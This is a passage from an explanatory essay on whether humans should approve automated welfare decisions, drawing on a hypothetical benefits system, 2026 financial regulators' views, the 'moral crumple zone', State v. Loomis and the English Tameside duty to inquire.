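Some of the researchers who ran the experiments reached similar conclusions. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), which presents the Joint Research Centre's findings, calls for a shift from individual oversight to an integrated system that addresses both human and AI biases. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that hospitals and developers may be better placed than a busy doctor to detect a malfunction, because they can monitor results across many patients. For example, a month of data would clearly show a sudden rise in the share of heart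 sounds that a system labels abnormal, which would be almost impossible to notice in one afternoon.

The main practical objection to Green's proposal is that good evidence requires many cases. To distinguish an error rate of 10% from one of 10.5% by comparing two separate groups, the welfare office would need more than 50,000 cases in each, which is more than it handles in a year. It could detect larger failures much sooner, though, and the American bail trials show that a public body can run such a test during normal work. The office could randomly choose which officers' files come with a recommendation, have experienced staff decide a sample of those files from scratch, and compare the errors before it commits to the tool.

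## Why a person should decide, and who answers for the decision

If the welfare office runs such a test and finds that design D makes fewer mistakes alone than with its officers, it would need a reason other than accuracy to keep an officer's signature on every refusal. People who want a human to make such decisions usually give one of four reasons: people catch errors, they notice what is unusual about a case, being judged by a machine slights a person's dignity, and somebody has to answer for the result.

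### Catching errors

The argument from error holds only if the system is sometimes wrong, a person often notices, and the same person doesn't overturn too many correct results. The evidence on error-catching suggests that people meet the last two conditions in some settings but not in others, and both become harder to meet as systems improve.

But an accurate system can make all its mistakes about the same kind of person, whereas officers who occasionally misread a file spread their errors fairly widely. Suppose design D is wrong in 20 of 1,000 cases. If it misdates late wages, most of those errors may concern people whose last employer paid late, and those people will lose every time they apply.

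The office can discover this without reading every file. If experienced staff decide 300 randomly chosen cases from scratch, they should find about six errors, and if five of those involve late wages, the provider knows what to fix. So when the system is more accurate than its reviewers, the argument still supports making somebody responsible for testing and correcting the system, but no longer supports human judgement in every case.

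### Noticing what is unusual

An applicant's tax record might show income in April because a former employer paid her by mistake, even though she has since returned the money. The office's rules don't mention this situation, and the system may never have processed a case like it, but an officer who hears her explanation can see that it matters.

The argument is that rules and past cases can't anticipate everything, that a decision about someone's livelihood should take account of whatever is relevant, and that people can recognise a relevant fact nobody told them to look for. English law has a similar principle. Since the *British Oxygen* case of 1970, public bodies with discretion may follow a policy, but they must be willing to listen to anyone with something new to say.

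The main objection is that most cases aren't unusual, and people handle the ordinary ones less consistently than the system does. Suppose ten of 1,000 applicants have unusual circumstances. The system decides correctly for 99% of the ordinary applicants but only 20% of the unusual ones, while officers decide correctly for 95% and 80%. The system alone makes about 18 errors, and the officers alone make about 52. Giving every case to an officer would prevent six wrong decisions on unusual applicants but add about 40 on ordinary ones.

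Sending officers only the cases that need them would be better. If all ten unusual applicants ask for an officer, along with 90 others, the total falls to about 16 errors. But if only five of the unusual applicants ask, the total is about 19, slightly worse than the system alone. The office would therefore have to tell people that they can ask and what sort of circumstances to mention.

A better system could weaken this argument too. A language model can read a letter about a returned payment and may understand it as well as an officer does. If it also handles unusual cases better than officers, this argument fails for the same reason as the argument from error.

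### Being judged by a machine

Some people would object to a machine refusing them a benefit even if it never made a mistake. They believe that a person who loses her income deserves a judgement from someone who can understand what the loss means to her. A machine can't understand this, so they see even a correct refusal as a slight.

Writers on weapons that choose their own targets often make this argument. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) reports that the philosopher Eggert identifies dignity as one of three problems with "meaningful human control" over such weapons, alongside compliance and responsibility. The paper recognises the same problems in healthcare and finance.

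But an officer who signs a refusal without reading it hasn't understood the applicant's situation either. Some applicants would also rather send a form to a computer than explain their bank statements to an official who suspects them of fraud, and few people feel insulted when a computer grants their claim. The argument therefore supports letting applicants speak to a person before a serious refusal more than it supports requiring an official's signature.

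Improving the system's accuracy cannot defeat this argument, which does not depend on accuracy. But if officers wrongly refuse 30 more people per 1,000 than the system would, those 30 may not feel that the office has respected their dignity. The office could let applicants choose who decides, since their dignity is at stake, but that works only if the options are reasonably equal. An applicant who can't pay the rent has little choice if the system answers today and an officer would take six weeks.

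### Having someone to answer for it

Someone who loses a benefit should be able to ask a person why, and that person should face consequences if there was no good reason. Nobody can fire, fine or shame software, even if it can generate an explanation. Many people therefore conclude that a person must make each decision.

That conclusion doesn't follow. British ministers answer to Parliament for thousands of decisions that officials make in their name, most of which they never see. The courts accepted this arrangement in the *Carltona* case in 1943. The head of the welfare office could answer for design D in much the same way. The head could also do more about its faults than an officer correcting one letter, because the head can change the contract, the staffing or the software.

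But the head may not be able to explain why a particular woman lost her benefit. The woman also needs someone who can look up what counted against her and has the power to reverse the decision. That person could step in afterwards, so even this doesn't strictly require human judgement before the decision. She would, however, have to live without the money while she waits.

| Reason for a human decision | Does it survive if the system is more accurate? | What it requires |
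|---|---|---|
| People catch errors | Not for individual cases | People who test and correct the system |
| People notice the unusual | Only if people are still better at unusual cases | Human judgement in the cases that need it |
| A machine's judgement slights dignity | Yes | A person who hears the applicant before a serious refusal |
| Someone must be answerable | Yes | A person responsible for the system, and someone who can explain and reopen a case |

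The dignity argument alone could justify human judgement in every serious refusal by a highly accurate system, and it is the argument people are most likely to dispute.

### What financial regulators said in 2026

*Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reports that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which sets global standards, also suggested in May that overall accountability for a system matters more than approval of each output. They considered human checks on individual outputs inadequate for managing the risks of generative AI. They wanted firms to assign responsibility for the integrity of the entire process, as firms would have done before they used AI.

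Sarah Breeden, deputy governor of the Bank of England, told a central banking forum in Portugal that having a person in the loop for everything an AI agent does is unlikely to be realistic, according to FStech's *Bank of England warns agentic AI could require new regulatory approach*. Firms had made similar comments to the Bank. The Bank's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026) reports that several participants wanted more emphasis on testing, monitoring and limits on what AI systems may do. These participants came from banks and insurers, which would save money if they needed fewer reviewers.

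British banking already has a way to hold a named person responsible for a system. Since 2016, senior managers have had to take reasonable steps to prevent failures in the areas they run. When the bank TSB moved its customers to a new IT platform in 2018, many of them lost access to their accounts. In 2023, regulators fined TSB's former chief information officer £81,620 for not making sure that the bank properly managed the supplier responsible for the move, even though he had not approved any individual transaction.

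The regulators still see a use for human approval, however. In draft guidance from June 2026, the Financial Stability Board lists it as one of several forms of oversight, suitable where accuracy matters more than speed, such as in approving a health insurance claim. The Board also says overseers need the ability, authority and incentive to intervene. It recommends performance measures that reward good oversight decisions, and recommends that the people who monitor a system after its launch be different from those who built it.

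The final version, published in October, went further by calling for more intensive human oversight of higher-risk uses and clear triggers for when an agent must ask for approval, according to The Express Tribune's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026). The FSB also dropped a recommendation to treat AI as "synthetic employees" and warned instead that agents "do not reason like humans". So the regulators' doubts are mainly about relying on human approval everywhere.

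Their approach also suits some risks better than others. If a bank's AI misjudges an investment, the bank loses its own money, so it has a strong reason to improve the process. But if design D wrongly refuses a claim, the office saves money and the applicant misses a rent payment. A named manager would help her only if somebody outside the office could discover the error and make the manager answer for it.

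### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. The term refers to the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the people inside, but here the person who takes the blame protects the system and the organisation behind it.

One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A light on the control panel showed the operators that a valve had received the signal to close, but not that it was still open. Many people blamed the operators for misunderstanding what was happening. The officer in design D has a similar problem, because the system uses the date the wages arrived but the officer needs the date the woman earned them.

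A more recent case shows that the person in the crumple zone can also be at fault. In 2018, an Uber test car driving itself in Arizona killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The car detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but never identified her as a pedestrian. Investigators found that the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking at a phone. They also criticised Uber, which had reduced the crew from two people to one and had done too little to keep drivers attentive. Prosecutors decided that Uber wasn't criminally liable. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

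One reply to Elish is that people work more carefully when they know they will have to answer for the result, and there is some evidence for this. In an experiment published in 2000, Linda Skitka and colleagues told some participants they would have to justify their overall performance or their accuracy on a simulated flight task. These participants made fewer errors of automation bias than the others. If an office never asks officers about their mistakes, they probably won't search carefully for the payslip.

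But accountability can improve only what a person can change. Reviewing eighty files at ten minutes each takes more than 13 hours, so an officer cannot finish them in a working day, even under threat of discipline. The threat might also discourage officers from overriding the system. If managers investigate overrides but never agreements, the safest choice for an officer is to agree.

If the office allowed 30 seconds per case, most of the blame for a wrong refusal belongs to the manager who set that target. The provider also deserves some, because its system confuses the two dates. In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, a September 2026 report on British law, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights objects that developers have too much freedom to pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems. The committee wants responsibility to lie with whoever is best able to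 prevent the harm.

The law can also reward a company for putting someone in the crumple zone. Wilson and colleagues describe how the EU's proposed AI Liability Directive, since withdrawn by the Commission, created this problem. The proposal excluded systems in which a human played a role, so companies had a reason to say that a person was "in the loop" without explaining what that person did. Wilson and colleagues call it "humanwashing" when this phrase makes a system sound safe but the person has no evident effect. They recommend asking what effect the person has on decisions and what evidence there is for it.

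### What the warnings in *State v. Loomis* achieved

American and English courts have each had to decide what an official must do before relying on someone else's assessment. The American case concerned Eric Loomis, who pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Before sentencing, the judge received a report with scores from COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates the risk of reoffending. It rated Loomis high risk on all three scales. The judge mentioned the scores and sentenced him to six years in prison, followed by five years of supervision.

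Loomis appealed, partly because the company kept its method secret and he couldn't check whether his scores were accurate. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence. It held that judges may consider such scores but may not use them to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. Judges also may not treat a score as the deciding factor in whether an offender can safely stay in the community. They must give other reasons that independently support the sentence.

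The court required every report containing the scores to include written warnings to the judge that the method is a trade secret, that the scores describe groups rather than individuals, and that nobody had yet validated the tool on Wisconsin's population. The reports must also include warnings that some studies had raised concerns about higher scores for minority offenders, and that the company hadn't developed the tool for sentencing.

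The warnings are useful to defence lawyers, who gained a list of weaknesses backed by the court's authority, but much less useful to judges. A judge who reads that the scores may be too high for some minority offenders still doesn't know whether this defendant's score is too high, or by how much. A 2017 comment in the *Harvard Law Review* expressed doubt that the warnings would make judges much more sceptical. There seems to be little direct evidence on whether the warnings changed any sentences, though they didn't change Loomis's.

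A judge can meet the requirement to give independent reasons, which seems stronger, even after the score has influenced the decision. Loomis's judge said the sentence would have been the same without COMPAS. This may be true, but even an honest judge can't easily know it. The Dane County bail trial, which tested a different score in the same state, suggests that seeing the recommendation affected at least six decisions in every 100, and the judges probably couldn't have said which ones.

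If the same rule applied to design D, the officer could consider the recommendation to refuse but would need an independent reason. The officer could copy the system's own reason, "Income received in April", without opening the file, and it would seem independent because it comes from the tax record. The rule would be useful only if it required a reason based on something the system hadn't already interpreted, such as the payslip.

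A warning on the officer's screen would have the same weakness if it said only that the system can make mistakes. A warning that the system may treat late wages as current income would be far better, because it would tell the officer what to check. The office can write that warning only if somebody has tested the system and found the fault.

### The *Tameside* duty to inquire

English law requires a public authority to inform itself before it decides. The duty is named after a case about schools in Tameside, reported in 1977. Tameside council had agreed to replace its selective grammar schools with comprehensive schools. After an election, the new council wanted to keep the grammar schools, which meant selecting pupils within a few months. Teachers threatened not to cooperate. The education secretary considered the new plan unreasonable and ordered the council to carry out the original one.

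The House of Lords ruled against the education secretary. *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* (Huq, 2026) explains that Lord Diplock considered whether the minister had asked the right question and whether he had taken reasonable steps to get the information he needed to answer it. The right question was whether the difficulties made it unreasonable for the council to proceed, not whether the selection procedure was satisfactory. The minister knew about the teachers' threat but hadn't established whether the council could manage a reasonably satisfactory selection without the teachers.

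Both questions apply to the officer in design D. The officer has to decide whether the woman is entitled to benefit, which depends on when she earned her wages. Asking only whether the recommendation looks plausible doesn't address her entitlement, and the officer can't make real progress on that question without opening the file.

Huq argues that the duty of reasonable inquiry should extend to the suitability and reliability of an AI system, as well as the facts of the case, where the system materially influences a decision. How much an authority must find out depends on the statute and on how heavily it relies on the system. The post, published on 2 December 2026, is an academic argument, not a court ruling. But it seems a natural extension of *Tameside*, since an authority that relies on a recommendation needs some reason to think it is sound. The law firm Browne Jacobson's *AI in local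 decision making* similarly warns councils that they may struggle to defend a decision if they can't explain the origin, relevance or quality of its main inputs.

On this view, the less time an office spends reading files, the more it has to test the system. If officers study every file and treat the recommendation as one opinion, the office may need to know fairly little about the system. If they spend a minute on each case, the decision rests mostly on the recommendation, and the office should know how often the system is wrong and about whom. A supplier's claim of 98% accuracy wouldn't be enough to establish whom the errors affect, because cases involving late wages could make up most of the other 2%.

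It would be unreasonable to expect each officer to carry out these tests. The legal duty belongs to the authority, so managers could test the system and tell officers what they found. Because the duty is the authority's, *Tameside* is also less likely to create a moral crumple zone. A court that finds the authority's inquiries about the system inadequate will rule against the authority, not the officer who signed the refusal.

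The duty is limited, however. Huq cites the *Plantagenet Alliance* case of 2014, a dispute about where to rebury Richard III, in which the court said that an authority mainly decides for itself what to investigate. A court intervenes only if no reasonable authority could have been satisfied with the information it had, not just because more inquiry would have been sensible.

The legal scholar Paul Craig questions whether this standard is demanding enough for AI and suggests closer review where fundamental rights or other important interests are at risk. Huq replies that the existing standard can adapt, because when an authority relies heavily on a system, information about that system becomes central to a rational decision. The two views would differ most over an office that did a little checking, such as one whose managers read the supplier's test results and asked two other councils about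 the product. A court using the existing standard might well accept this, while a court applying Craig's closer review could ask why nobody had tested late wages.

Judges may be able to demand more without a new standard. According to *The Tameside Duty Under the Adults At Risk Policy* (Kumar-Banerjee, 2026), a recent case suggests that the home secretary has a stricter duty of inquiry in some immigration detention decisions than people had thought. But detention takes away someone's liberty, and a court may be less strict about unemployment benefit.

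Another case that Huq cites, *Balajigari* (2019), is closer to the woman's. The Home Office had refused migrants permission to settle because the earnings in their visa applications didn't match their tax records. The Court of Appeal said that information matters more when an authority has wide discretion. That helps her only a little, because the income rules leave the officer almost no discretion. But the court also held that officials who suspect dishonesty must tell the applicant and let them respond before refusing. If the officer thinks she hid her April income, asking her about it first would probably uncover the payslip.

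She would do better to appeal on the facts than to rely on *Tameside*. A British benefits tribunal can look at the payslip and decide that she is entitled to the money. A court that finds the office's inquiry inadequate will usually only tell it to decide again. She would also first have to learn that a system had recommended her refusal. The duty is more useful to a charity or a group of applicants who notice that the office keeps refusing people with late wages, because they can ask a court to examine what the office knew about the system when it relied on the recommendations.
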